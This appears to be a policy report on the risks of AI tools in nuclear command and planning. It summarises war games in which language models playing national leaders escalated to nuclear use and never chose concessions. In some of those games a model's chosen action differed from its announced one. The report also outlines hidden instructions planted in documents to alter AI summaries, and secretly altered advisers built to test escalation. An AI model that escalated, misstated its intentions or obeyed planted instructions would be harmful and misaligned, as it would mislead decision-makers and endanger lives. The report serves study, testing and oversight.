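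Nuclear planners work more slowly than the staff who chose targets in Iran, and they can revise a war plan over months. But they still depend on records of what stands at each site. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the military's main target databases, also keeps the vulnerability numbers used in nuclear planning. An outdated record could survive a long review if each reviewer assumed that another person or a program had already checked a recent photograph.

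### Screening the people who use AI

The United States already vets everyone involved in its nuclear mission for fitness through the Personnel Reliability Program. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues, in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, that the programme will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command and control. He points to public reports of people whose behaviour changed after interacting with AI systems. A crew member or staff officer could be stable and well trained when the military first vets him, but become less stable after months of long conversations with a chatbot.

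Panda does not say what the screeners should look for. They might ask whether an officer still reaches conclusions without the tool, or whether he has begun to treat it as a confidant. Either standard would be hard to enforce. An officer who could lose his post for admitting to heavy chatbot use would have a good reason to hide it, and Panda acknowledges that the existing programme has had lapses. Supervisors would also need to know about conversations on private phones, which raises privacy objections.

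The programme is designed to find the unusual person who shouldn't be near a nuclear weapon. It is well suited to detecting the behavioural changes that worry Panda, which seem to affect some users badly and most hardly at all. It is much less suited to detecting automation bias, because reliable people ordinarily accept plausible advice when they are short of time. An exercise with a planted error would reveal more about automation bias than an interview would. Commanders could run the exercise on whole teams, record who opened the original report, and repeat it when the software changed.

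A programme built around nuclear duties could also leave out intelligence analysts who write about foreign missile forces. These analysts may never go near an American weapon, though their summaries may reach the president. Fully vetting all of them would be expensive and would probably catch few problems. Including them in the exercises would be cheaper.

Panda warns against looking only at individuals or only at software. He attributes some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, to misperception, poor communication and badly designed incentives as much as to the weapons. He expects pressure to deploy AI quickly to make a good safety culture hard to maintain. Central Command's civilian-harm team before Minab is an example of what he means. Its one remaining member may have been entirely reliable, but nobody asked that person to look at the target.

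## Whether AI advice or cyber weakness makes escalation more likely

A false assessment that nobody catches raises the risk of nuclear war only if it changes what leaders do. Real nuclear crises are too rare to show how often that would happen, so researchers mostly rely on war games, in which people or language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. One large game tested the effect of a cyber weakness using human players and no AI.

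### A way into the rival's nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, report on a game that 580 people played in 115 teams. Most players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour, and both countries had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the region. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

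The researchers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had a cyber exploit that let them enter the neighbour's NC3 and would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned from intelligence reports that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their NC3. Others had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the rest had neither. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and nobody played the neighbour's response.

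| Team's position | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half that rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, about 9% did, and all of them had the exploit. The rates in the two positions with the exploit were 21% and 11%. If each position had about 28 teams, that is six teams and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if the exploit had no effect, the probability of all nine teams coming from the half that had it would be less than 1 in 500.

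The exploit also encouraged counterforce plans, which aim to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 43 teams described such plans, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on the neighbour's NC3. Of those 39, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players called the cyberattack a less escalatory option, partly because they thought it could stay hidden, but a government that suddenly found it couldn't launch its weapons might see it as far more escalatory.

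Players trusted the exploit more than their instructions justified. The handouts gave nearly the same warnings about uncertainty for the exploit and the vulnerability, but players tended to emphasize the exploit and downplay the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, so their percentages don't estimate how often real governments would strike. But the results suggest that people become more willing to attack a rival's nuclear forces when they think they can disarm it. An AI adviser might create the same belief without any cyber weapon, for example by overstating how many of the rival's mobile launchers it had located. That is an inference, because no team in the game had an AI adviser.

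### The pressure on each side

A state that holds an exploit has reason to keep it secret but also to use it quickly, because its rival may find and fix the vulnerability at any time. Lindsay warns that attacks on NC3 give states incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A rival that doesn't know its forces are blocked may keep making threats it can no longer carry out and be surprised when the other side ignores them.

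A state that suspects tampering may distrust its own warning system and dismiss a real attack as a trick. It may also fear that it must use its weapons or lose them, as Ford warned. Many earlier scholars expected this fear to make a first strike more likely.

In the game, the vulnerability mostly encouraged restraint rather than escalation. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One survey respondent said they "thought NC3 might be compromised". This restraint is only partly reassuring, because a government that doubts its weapons will work may also fail to deter an attack.

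Some teams planned to automate a launch or delegate launch authority to lower-level commanders, so that a cyberattack on the centre could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to inform the neighbour.

Announcing a plan to automate a nuclear response could look like good strategy. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and samples of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied the threat that Russia made against countries helping to defend Estonia. They found some evidence that a nuclear threat was more credible or effective when an automated system would carry it out, though the results differed between their studies. The public thought that automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of parliament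 did not. A government worried about its command network might therefore automate its response to strengthen its threats, and in doing so remove the people who could recognise a false warning.

### Language models as leaders

Other researchers have tested how language models act when they play leaders in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models were prone to sudden escalation. The most aggressive, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not further trained using human ratings of its answers.

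In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and announced an intended action. They then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the choice could differ from the announcement. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had chosen. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this had happened.

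At least one model reached tactical nuclear use, a limited strike on a military target, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation in the games it played.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against major cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
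| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, through simulated accidents |

The 95% figure may slightly overstate how often models fired nuclear weapons. Two of the actions ranked above tactical use are threats, so a model that threatened cities without firing anything would count towards it. But the lack of compromise is clear. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and in more than 300 turns no model chose any of them. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

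GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it typically peaked at moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it typically peaked between threatening major cities and issuing a final nuclear warning, and it won six games out of eight. Payne says he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because some scenarios always had a deadline and others never did. He also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

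Even so, anyone buying an AI adviser should take the possibility seriously. A military might test a model in exercises without time pressure, find its advice cautious, and then consult it when a missile warning leaves the president ten minutes to decide. Payne's games suggest that the tests could be a poor guide to what the model would recommend then.

One scenario resembles a crisis that begins with false intelligence. The players are told that the opponent is in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike, that intelligence agencies have high confidence in this, and that hesitation means annihilation. The two sides don't get separate briefings, so both models seem to have received the same warning about each other. Two of the three moves to all-out war came in this scenario, one of them through a simulated accident. But in one game Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking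 defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated on that turn. A model can therefore question an alarming briefing, although these few games don't show how reliably models do so.

Payne's games had much more nuclear escalation than one might expect from Rivera and colleagues' earlier experiment, but this doesn't prove that newer models are more aggressive. The earlier experiment had one model play every country, while Payne's models faced different opponents, remembered past deceptions and competed to win. The models also change quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones he tested, and OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5.2.

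### What the rules rewarded

The scoring in Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore tended to widen the gap and lose territory. Threats against cities also counted for less until one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The models received descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, but they had access to the change in territory after each turn.

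The instructions also encouraged escalation. Besides the warning about an imminent strike, the instructions for a leader in one scenario stated that defeat would destroy the political system and that "all options must be considered". A model that then chose nuclear weapons may have been following its instructions.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and could describe any move instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

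The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether escalation comes from the models or the games. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, varying whether it has a set goal and whether it chooses from a menu. If goals turn out to be the cause, that would hardly reassure a real military staff, because an officer who asks a model how to retake an island has already given it a goal.

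Training data is another possible explanation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That limits Payne's study as a forecast of war, but a government considering a model as an adviser needs evidence about how models behave.

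Simple changes to the instructions can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model whose makers had done little to limit harmful output. They scored actions from −2 for a peaceful one to 60 for a nuclear one.

- With the original instructions, the average score per country was 6.37.
- After they reduced the randomness of the model's answers to almost nothing, it was 3.33.
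- After they added a short request to think about de-escalation before acting, it was 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared.

A summary of research on escalation, about as long as the request, reduced the average by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. Their results do show that a careful user can get calmer output, at least from this model. But if fewer than 50 words can make a model much more peaceful, an adversary might be able to make it more aggressive by hiding a few words in a document, which the experiment didn't test.

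Advice that leads to less escalation isn't always better. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered immediately would have scored very well for avoiding escalation. A president needs an adviser who can recognise when restraint would prevent an attack and when it would invite one.

### Models and people compared

Human players also escalate, so models should be compared with people in the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to how the scenario was framed. This is better evidence of a difference between models and people than comparing Payne's 95% with the 9%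 of human teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario.

Those two figures count different things. Each human team made one plan for that scenario, while Payne's models made a new choice every turn. Suppose that two sides each had a 9% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, and that they played for 11 turns, the average length of Payne's games with a deadline. The chance that at least one side would use them is

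1 − 0.91²² ≈ 87%

Real leaders would not face the same independent chance on each turn, but the calculation shows that the number of decisions could account for much of the gap.

Simulated leaders lose nothing in a nuclear war, which is a common objection to the model games. Human players are also unharmed, but most of them still tried hard to avoid nuclear war. They bring their fears and habits of judgement to the game, and they have to persuade their teammates. One head of state in Schneider and colleagues' game pressed for nuclear use and reported being "overruled and impeached" by the team. An AI adviser would usually be one voice in such a group, so even aggressive advice might not decide the outcome.

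### People with an AI adviser

Payne doesn't expect anyone to give a chatbot control of missiles, but he told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The important question is then how reading that advice changes a person's decision, and a game played only by models can't test this.

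Some experiments come closer, such as Horowitz and Kahn's on identifying aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a similar task to compare participants from the US Military Academy with the public. But unlike identifying an aircraft, deciding how to respond to an invasion has no correct answer that researchers can check, and it requires a player to think about what the enemy will do next.

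Advice can also be popular without changing what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was very good at raising donations, but their AI was trying to persuade people, which may explain the different result. Both studies are weak evidence of how a cabinet would react under threat of attack.

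In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés played through about 24 hours of an Arctic crisis against an AI-run adversary, and specialists on Russia judged how realistic its behaviour was. Such practice might help an adviser imagine an enemy's reactions. But if the AI portrayed Russia as too aggressive or too timid, the players could carry that mistake into a real crisis.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that learning how AI influences real people making hard decisions should be a top priority. Researchers could study this by adapting Schneider and colleagues' game. Some teams would have no adviser, some a human adviser, some an AI adviser, and some an AI adviser that the researchers had secretly altered to exaggerate the threat. If the teams with the altered AI raised their alert level or attacked more often than the others, that would be direct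 evidence that corrupted advice can cause escalation.

### When nobody has attacked

The vulnerable teams in Schneider and colleagues' game received an intelligence report that the neighbour could carry out a cyberattack. They suffered no attack, but the report alone led some of them to plan an automated or delegated launch. A real report of this kind could be mistaken, or a third country could have planted it.

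Staff who already suspect an attack would find plenty of apparent evidence in an AI tool's ordinary mistakes. If a summarising tool makes an obvious mistake in 1 of every 200 summaries, and analysts ask for 4,000 during a week of crisis, they would find about 20 faulty summaries with no attacker involved. In a normal week they would blame the software. But if a security officer had just warned that a rival might have corrupted the tool, they could take the same mistakes as proof, especially as many would concern the rival's missiles, the subject of most reports that week.

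In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) identifies attacks that exploit trust as a cyber threat to nuclear stability. On the podcast *Horns of a Dilemma* (2026), she also warned about intelligence and surveillance networks becoming more entangled with AI. Even without an attack, a false suspicion of one could damage trust in these networks. Once that suspicion took hold, the president would have to ask which earlier briefings were wrong, perhaps including assurances that the rival was not preparing to strike. Analysts could recheck the original reports, but they would have thousands to read.

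Technical staff might be unable to rule out a backdoor in time. The rival could deny tampering, but it would do the same if it were guilty. If the government then put its nuclear forces on alert as a precaution, the rival would see them preparing for no apparent reason and might raise its own alert level.

The most dangerous response would be an order like the one that told commanders to launch after a successful attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Engineers took days to find the faulty chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980. A commander with such an order might have only minutes to decide whether a similar fault was an attack.

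## How analysts assess the risk

Nobody has recorded a case in which faulty or corrupted AI output led a state to use nuclear weapons, and governments keep most of the relevant systems secret. The historical record provides little evidence about the size of the risk. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual chance of nuclear use had been constant over those 81 years, it could have been as high as 3.6% and still have been consistent with the record at 95% confidence. An AI tool that raised the annual chance from 0.5% to 1% could therefore operate for decades without the increase being detectable from the record.

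Analysts have to use indirect methods. They sort AI tools by function, look for ways a fault could cause harm, consult experts, and test the tools in exercises.

### Sorting AI by function

Participants in the February 2026 roundtable of the Federation of American Scientists sorted nuclear uses of AI into eight functions:

| Function | What AI might do |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulate explosions and the ageing of warheads |
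| Situation monitoring | Combine sensor data and intelligence, including warnings of a launch |
| Decision-making | Support conferences of military leaders and advise the president |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targeting procedures |
| Communications | Route messages and strengthen the links that carry them |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predict when equipment will fail |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployments |
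| Force direction | Anything from making communications more resilient to launching weapons automatically |

Participants considered research less risky and thought decision support could present "extreme risks". The classification makes arguments more specific, but a single function can include both a fairly safe use and an extremely dangerous one, as the last row shows.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the range of uses that "decision-making" covers in a background paper for the roundtable. American presidents have a binder of reference material for urgent nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. The same pages could be put on a tablet, then supplemented with three-dimensional displays and links to databases. Later software might infer what the president was trying to find out, and eventually recommend courses of action. Long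 thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably add risk.

Long places force management at the low-risk end and planning fairly near it. American analysts already use machine learning to process satellite images, which inform much military targeting, and he writes that this has not produced risky results so far. The later strike on the school in Minab doesn't refute him, but it shows that a targeting error can go unnoticed for years, so the absence of known problems is weak evidence of safety.

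### Time pressure and human checking

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records a simpler test that presenters mentioned at an earlier workshop. The test is whether people can validate an AI tool's output and whether they must use it under time pressure. It is not an official standard.

The table applies both the classification and the test to three uses.

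| Use | Function | Time pressure | Can a person validate the output? | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the failure of a missile part | Diagnostics and maintenance | Rarely | Yes, by inspecting the part | Low |
| Summarising intelligence each day | Situation monitoring | Little on a normal day | Yes, by reading the original report | Low |
| Assessing a missile warning | Situation monitoring | Minutes | Partly, by consulting separate sensors | High |

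The classification puts the intelligence summary and the missile warning in the same category. The workshop test separates them, but it makes the summary look about as safe as the maintenance prediction. That is misleading because an analyst may write the summary in a calm period and an adviser may rely on it days later in an emergency, when the adviser has little time and may not have the original report.

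Even the analyst may be unable to validate every summary. If comparing one summary with its source takes 20 minutes, comparing 40 takes more than 13 hours, which is longer than a working day. An agency would get a more realistic answer by applying the test to everyone who will rely on the summary, including the last person to read it.

The missile-warning result is also open to dispute. Workshop participants listed early warning among the "low-stakes" uses, at least when older, rule-based software combines the data. Long thinks the added risk of a false alarm from AI is "likely modest" compared with the existing semi-automated process. He may be right, since staff already rely on software and can contact the sensor sites, but he gives no error rates. He also suggests adding intelligence on an adversary's readiness to the assessment, which could make the problem of shared software worse.

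### Two earlier assessments

Hruby and Miller's 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, rates each use of AI by its benefit, its risk and its effect on strategic stability. A stabilising use gives states less reason to strike first or build more weapons. The paper rates reliable communication as the most beneficial and least risky use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and automated retaliation as the most dangerous.

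Hruby and Miller also called decision support "relatively low risk", five years before the roundtable participants warned of extreme risks. The assessments probably differ partly because the term meant different things. Hruby and Miller mainly discussed software that combines battlefield data, displays options and calculates consequences, and they were unsure whether developing response options required AI. An assistant that writes persuasive advice is also decision support, but it raises different problems, so the older rating may not apply to it.

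Hruby and Miller's separate rating for stability is useful because a tool can be dangerous even when it works perfectly. If AI helped one state find another's mobile missiles before launch, the second state might adopt launch on warning for fear of losing them. Hruby and Miller also warned that incorrect analysis could pass from conventional military tools into NC3. They wanted people to validate information quickly and thoroughly when it moved between systems.

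At CNA, an American research organisation, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* for the State Department. They reviewed the literature and compiled a matrix of how the United States, Russia and China used AI in nuclear operations. They then imagined the AI-equipped nuclear forces each country might have in about 2035. At two day-long workshops, experts explored how those forces might interact in a crisis or war.

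The result was a list of mechanisms that could change the risk:

- Technical faults, human factors and leaders' misjudgements of the military balance could increase it.
- Safer and more secure weapons, forces better able to survive an attack, more time for decisions and help with de-escalation could reduce it.
- Improvements in maintenance, planning, decision support, missile defence and the performance of military forces could change it in either direction.

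AI can mislead a leader without a technical fault or an attacker. For example, a leader might ask an AI system whether the evidence suggests that an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The system takes the word to mean a probability above 50% and answers yes, but the leader understands it to mean something more certain. Sorting tools by function would be unlikely to reveal this danger.

McDonnell and colleagues rate the effect of AI in maintenance as uncertain, while workshop participants considered it low-risk and Lin (2025) lists predictive maintenance among AI's opportunities. Differences in how risk is defined may explain some of the disagreement. CNA counts both escalation and a failed attempt to use nuclear weapons as nuclear risks. Better maintenance could make a failed launch less likely, but more reliable missiles might frighten an adversary. Listing both effects does not establish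 which is larger.

### Calculating a probability

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) want governments to set a numerical limit on the risk, as regulators do for civil nuclear reactors. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear states could commit to keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year, whatever technology they use.

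Engineers estimate such risks with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI tool invents a threat once a year. Automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of these errors, staff miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and a leader launches in response to 1 in 1,000 of the errors that get through. The annual chance of a mistaken launch is

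1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

which is exactly 1 in 10 million. Now suppose that staff rely on the same faulty information as the automatic checks and miss half the errors. The risk becomes 50 times higher. The result therefore depends heavily on how often safeguards fail together, which is hard to measure without realistic tests.

Past experience can't confirm that the annual risk of an accidental launch is below 1 in 10 million, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without one. Analysts also can't measure how often false briefings lead presidents to launch, the way reactor engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail. Figures based on random faults might not apply to a deliberate attack, because an adversary could choose a moment when several safeguards were weak.

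Saltini and Pan accept that governments may not be able to quantify the risk with confidence, especially where it depends on people and organisations. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Even with uncertain figures, an event tree can also show which safeguard most needs testing.

### Why experts and war games can't supply the missing figure

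Experts on nuclear war can't improve their estimates the way weather forecasters do, by soon finding out whether they were right. Agreement among these experts is also less independent than it looks. Participants in both Federation of American Scientists events received background papers in advance, so many may have started with the same assumptions. Such meetings are better for finding overlooked dangers than for estimating how often those dangers would occur.

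War games have a different limitation. A simple estimate of the annual risk from false AI information would be

annual risk = crises per year × chance that false information reaches a leader × chance that it leads to nuclear use

The designers of a game create the crisis and decide what information the players receive, so the game can't measure the first two quantities. It might provide evidence about the third, but only for those players in that scenario. A game can still show whether groups behave differently, as when Schneider and colleagues gave some teams a cyber exploit.

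### Fail-safe reviews

Some of the missing evidence could come from inside governments. Williams, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommends that governments order comprehensive, periodic fail-safe reviews by independent experts. These reviews are meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

In its defence legislation for fiscal year 2022, the US Congress ordered a review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack. Little is public about who conducted the review or what they found, so outsiders can't tell how far it examined AI.

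Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that take AI into account. She says that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews:

- Systems behave largely as their designers intended.
- Human judgement remains central to decisions.
- Engineers can adequately test and validate the technology.

A language model raises doubts about all three, and nobody can test it on every document it might read. Reviewers would therefore have to study how staff use the tool as well as how the software works.

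To find the relevant AI tools, reviewers could take a finished briefing and trace each important claim back to its source, recording every tool involved. This would reveal tools that nobody had classed as nuclear, such as a summarising tool at an intelligence agency, which a list of certified nuclear systems would omit. It would also reveal cases where two apparently separate claims depended on the same model. It would not reveal tools that might become important only in a crisis, so reviewers would also need the wider map of conventional systems that Shanahan wants.

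### A testing framework for the Pentagon

A policy fellow's memo for the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard way to assess AI for nuclear weapons and NC3. It would work as follows:

1. Five organisations would write the guidance together. They are the Pentagon's policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads.
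2. Testers would measure how often a model confidently presents false information. They would use realistic conditions and data like the material it would handle in service, some of which may be secret.
3. They would observe people using the tool while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they exercised real oversight.
4. A red team, which plays the part of an adversary, would try known attacks on the model and its operators.
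5. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would use the framework to assess proposed systems.
6. DARPA and the digital office would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements and trade-offs for nuclear weapons.

The proposal doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. Strategic Command would help write the rules, apply them and use some of the tools, which makes the process less independent than a fail-safe review. None of the five organisations is an intelligence agency, so the framework might never examine a tool that summarises reports about foreign missiles.

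Analysts who only ask whether an AI tool is safe enough may miss a better option. After its workshop, the Federation of American Scientists recommended that governments compare AI with simpler technology or changes in doctrine. For example, if the aim is to give a president more time to decide, changing the policy on launch under attack might achieve more than faster software.

### Testing tools under attack and with their users

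Red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none. The result depends on the team's skill, time and knowledge of the system. The risk also depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make. If a hidden instruction changes a summary 1% of the time and an adversary plants it in 200 documents, the chance that it works at least once is about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. Each attempt also gives staff another chance to discover the attack, so a useful test would record both how often the attack worked and how often staff noticed it.

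Testing the model alone can give the wrong answer about which tool is safer. Suppose one model omits an important caveat from 2% of its summaries, but staff distrust it and catch 80% of the omissions, leaving errors in 0.4% of the summaries. A second model omits a caveat from only 1%, but staff trust it and catch just 30% of the omissions, leaving errors in 0.7%. The team using the less accurate model therefore produces more reliable work. This is why participants in the 2026 roundtable wanted to test people and software together.

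### Why certification doesn't last

A missile part that passes an inspection will probably work much the same way a month later, but a language model may not, because its supplier can replace it with a new version that performs better on most tasks and worse on an important one. If testers check 300 summaries and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. An agency that received a new model every month would have to check 3,600 summaries a year to maintain that level of confidence.

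Keeping one version of a model would reduce the amount of testing, but the conditions in which it is used would still change. An adversary might introduce a new missile or learn how to deceive the model, and users might come to trust it more and check it less. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that generic certification would suit models whose performance varies so much between tasks. They supported repeated testing that closely involves engineers and operators. An agency could certify one version for one task and require a new test whenever the version or the task changed.

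### Evidence that could change minds

People who disagree about the risk could agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

| Evidence | Would support greater concern | Would support less concern |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of AI use in nuclear briefings | Important claims came from AI summaries that nobody had compared with the originals | AI contributed little, or staff had traced every important claim |
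| Error rates under attack | Red teams often changed conclusions without staff noticing | Skilled teams with plenty of time rarely succeeded, or staff caught them |
| Trials with and without AI | Teams with AI accepted more false claims | Teams with AI caught more false claims, even under a deadline |
| Crisis exercises with a corrupted AI adviser | Players became more willing to escalate | Players questioned the advice and looked for other evidence |

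The audit should matter to both sides because nobody outside government knows how much AI contributes to nuclear briefings. If auditors found almost no AI-written material, the danger that Shanahan and Williams describe would seem less immediate. Finding many unchecked summaries would give supporters such as Peters a strong reason to demand better safeguards before expanding the use of AI.

A small audit could easily miss rare but serious AI errors. If 1 in 500 briefings contained one that nobody had caught, auditors who examined 100 briefings would have an 82% chance of finding none. They would need to examine about 1,500 briefings, or about four years of daily briefings, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Exercises that plant errors in briefings would provide evidence much sooner, although staff who knew about the test might check more carefully than usual.

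Without revealing any war plans, a government could publish how many briefings it had audited and how many of them contained unchecked AI material. It would have more reason to keep the red-team results secret, because they could show an adversary which tool to attack. Independent reviewers with security clearances could examine those results and publish an overall judgement.
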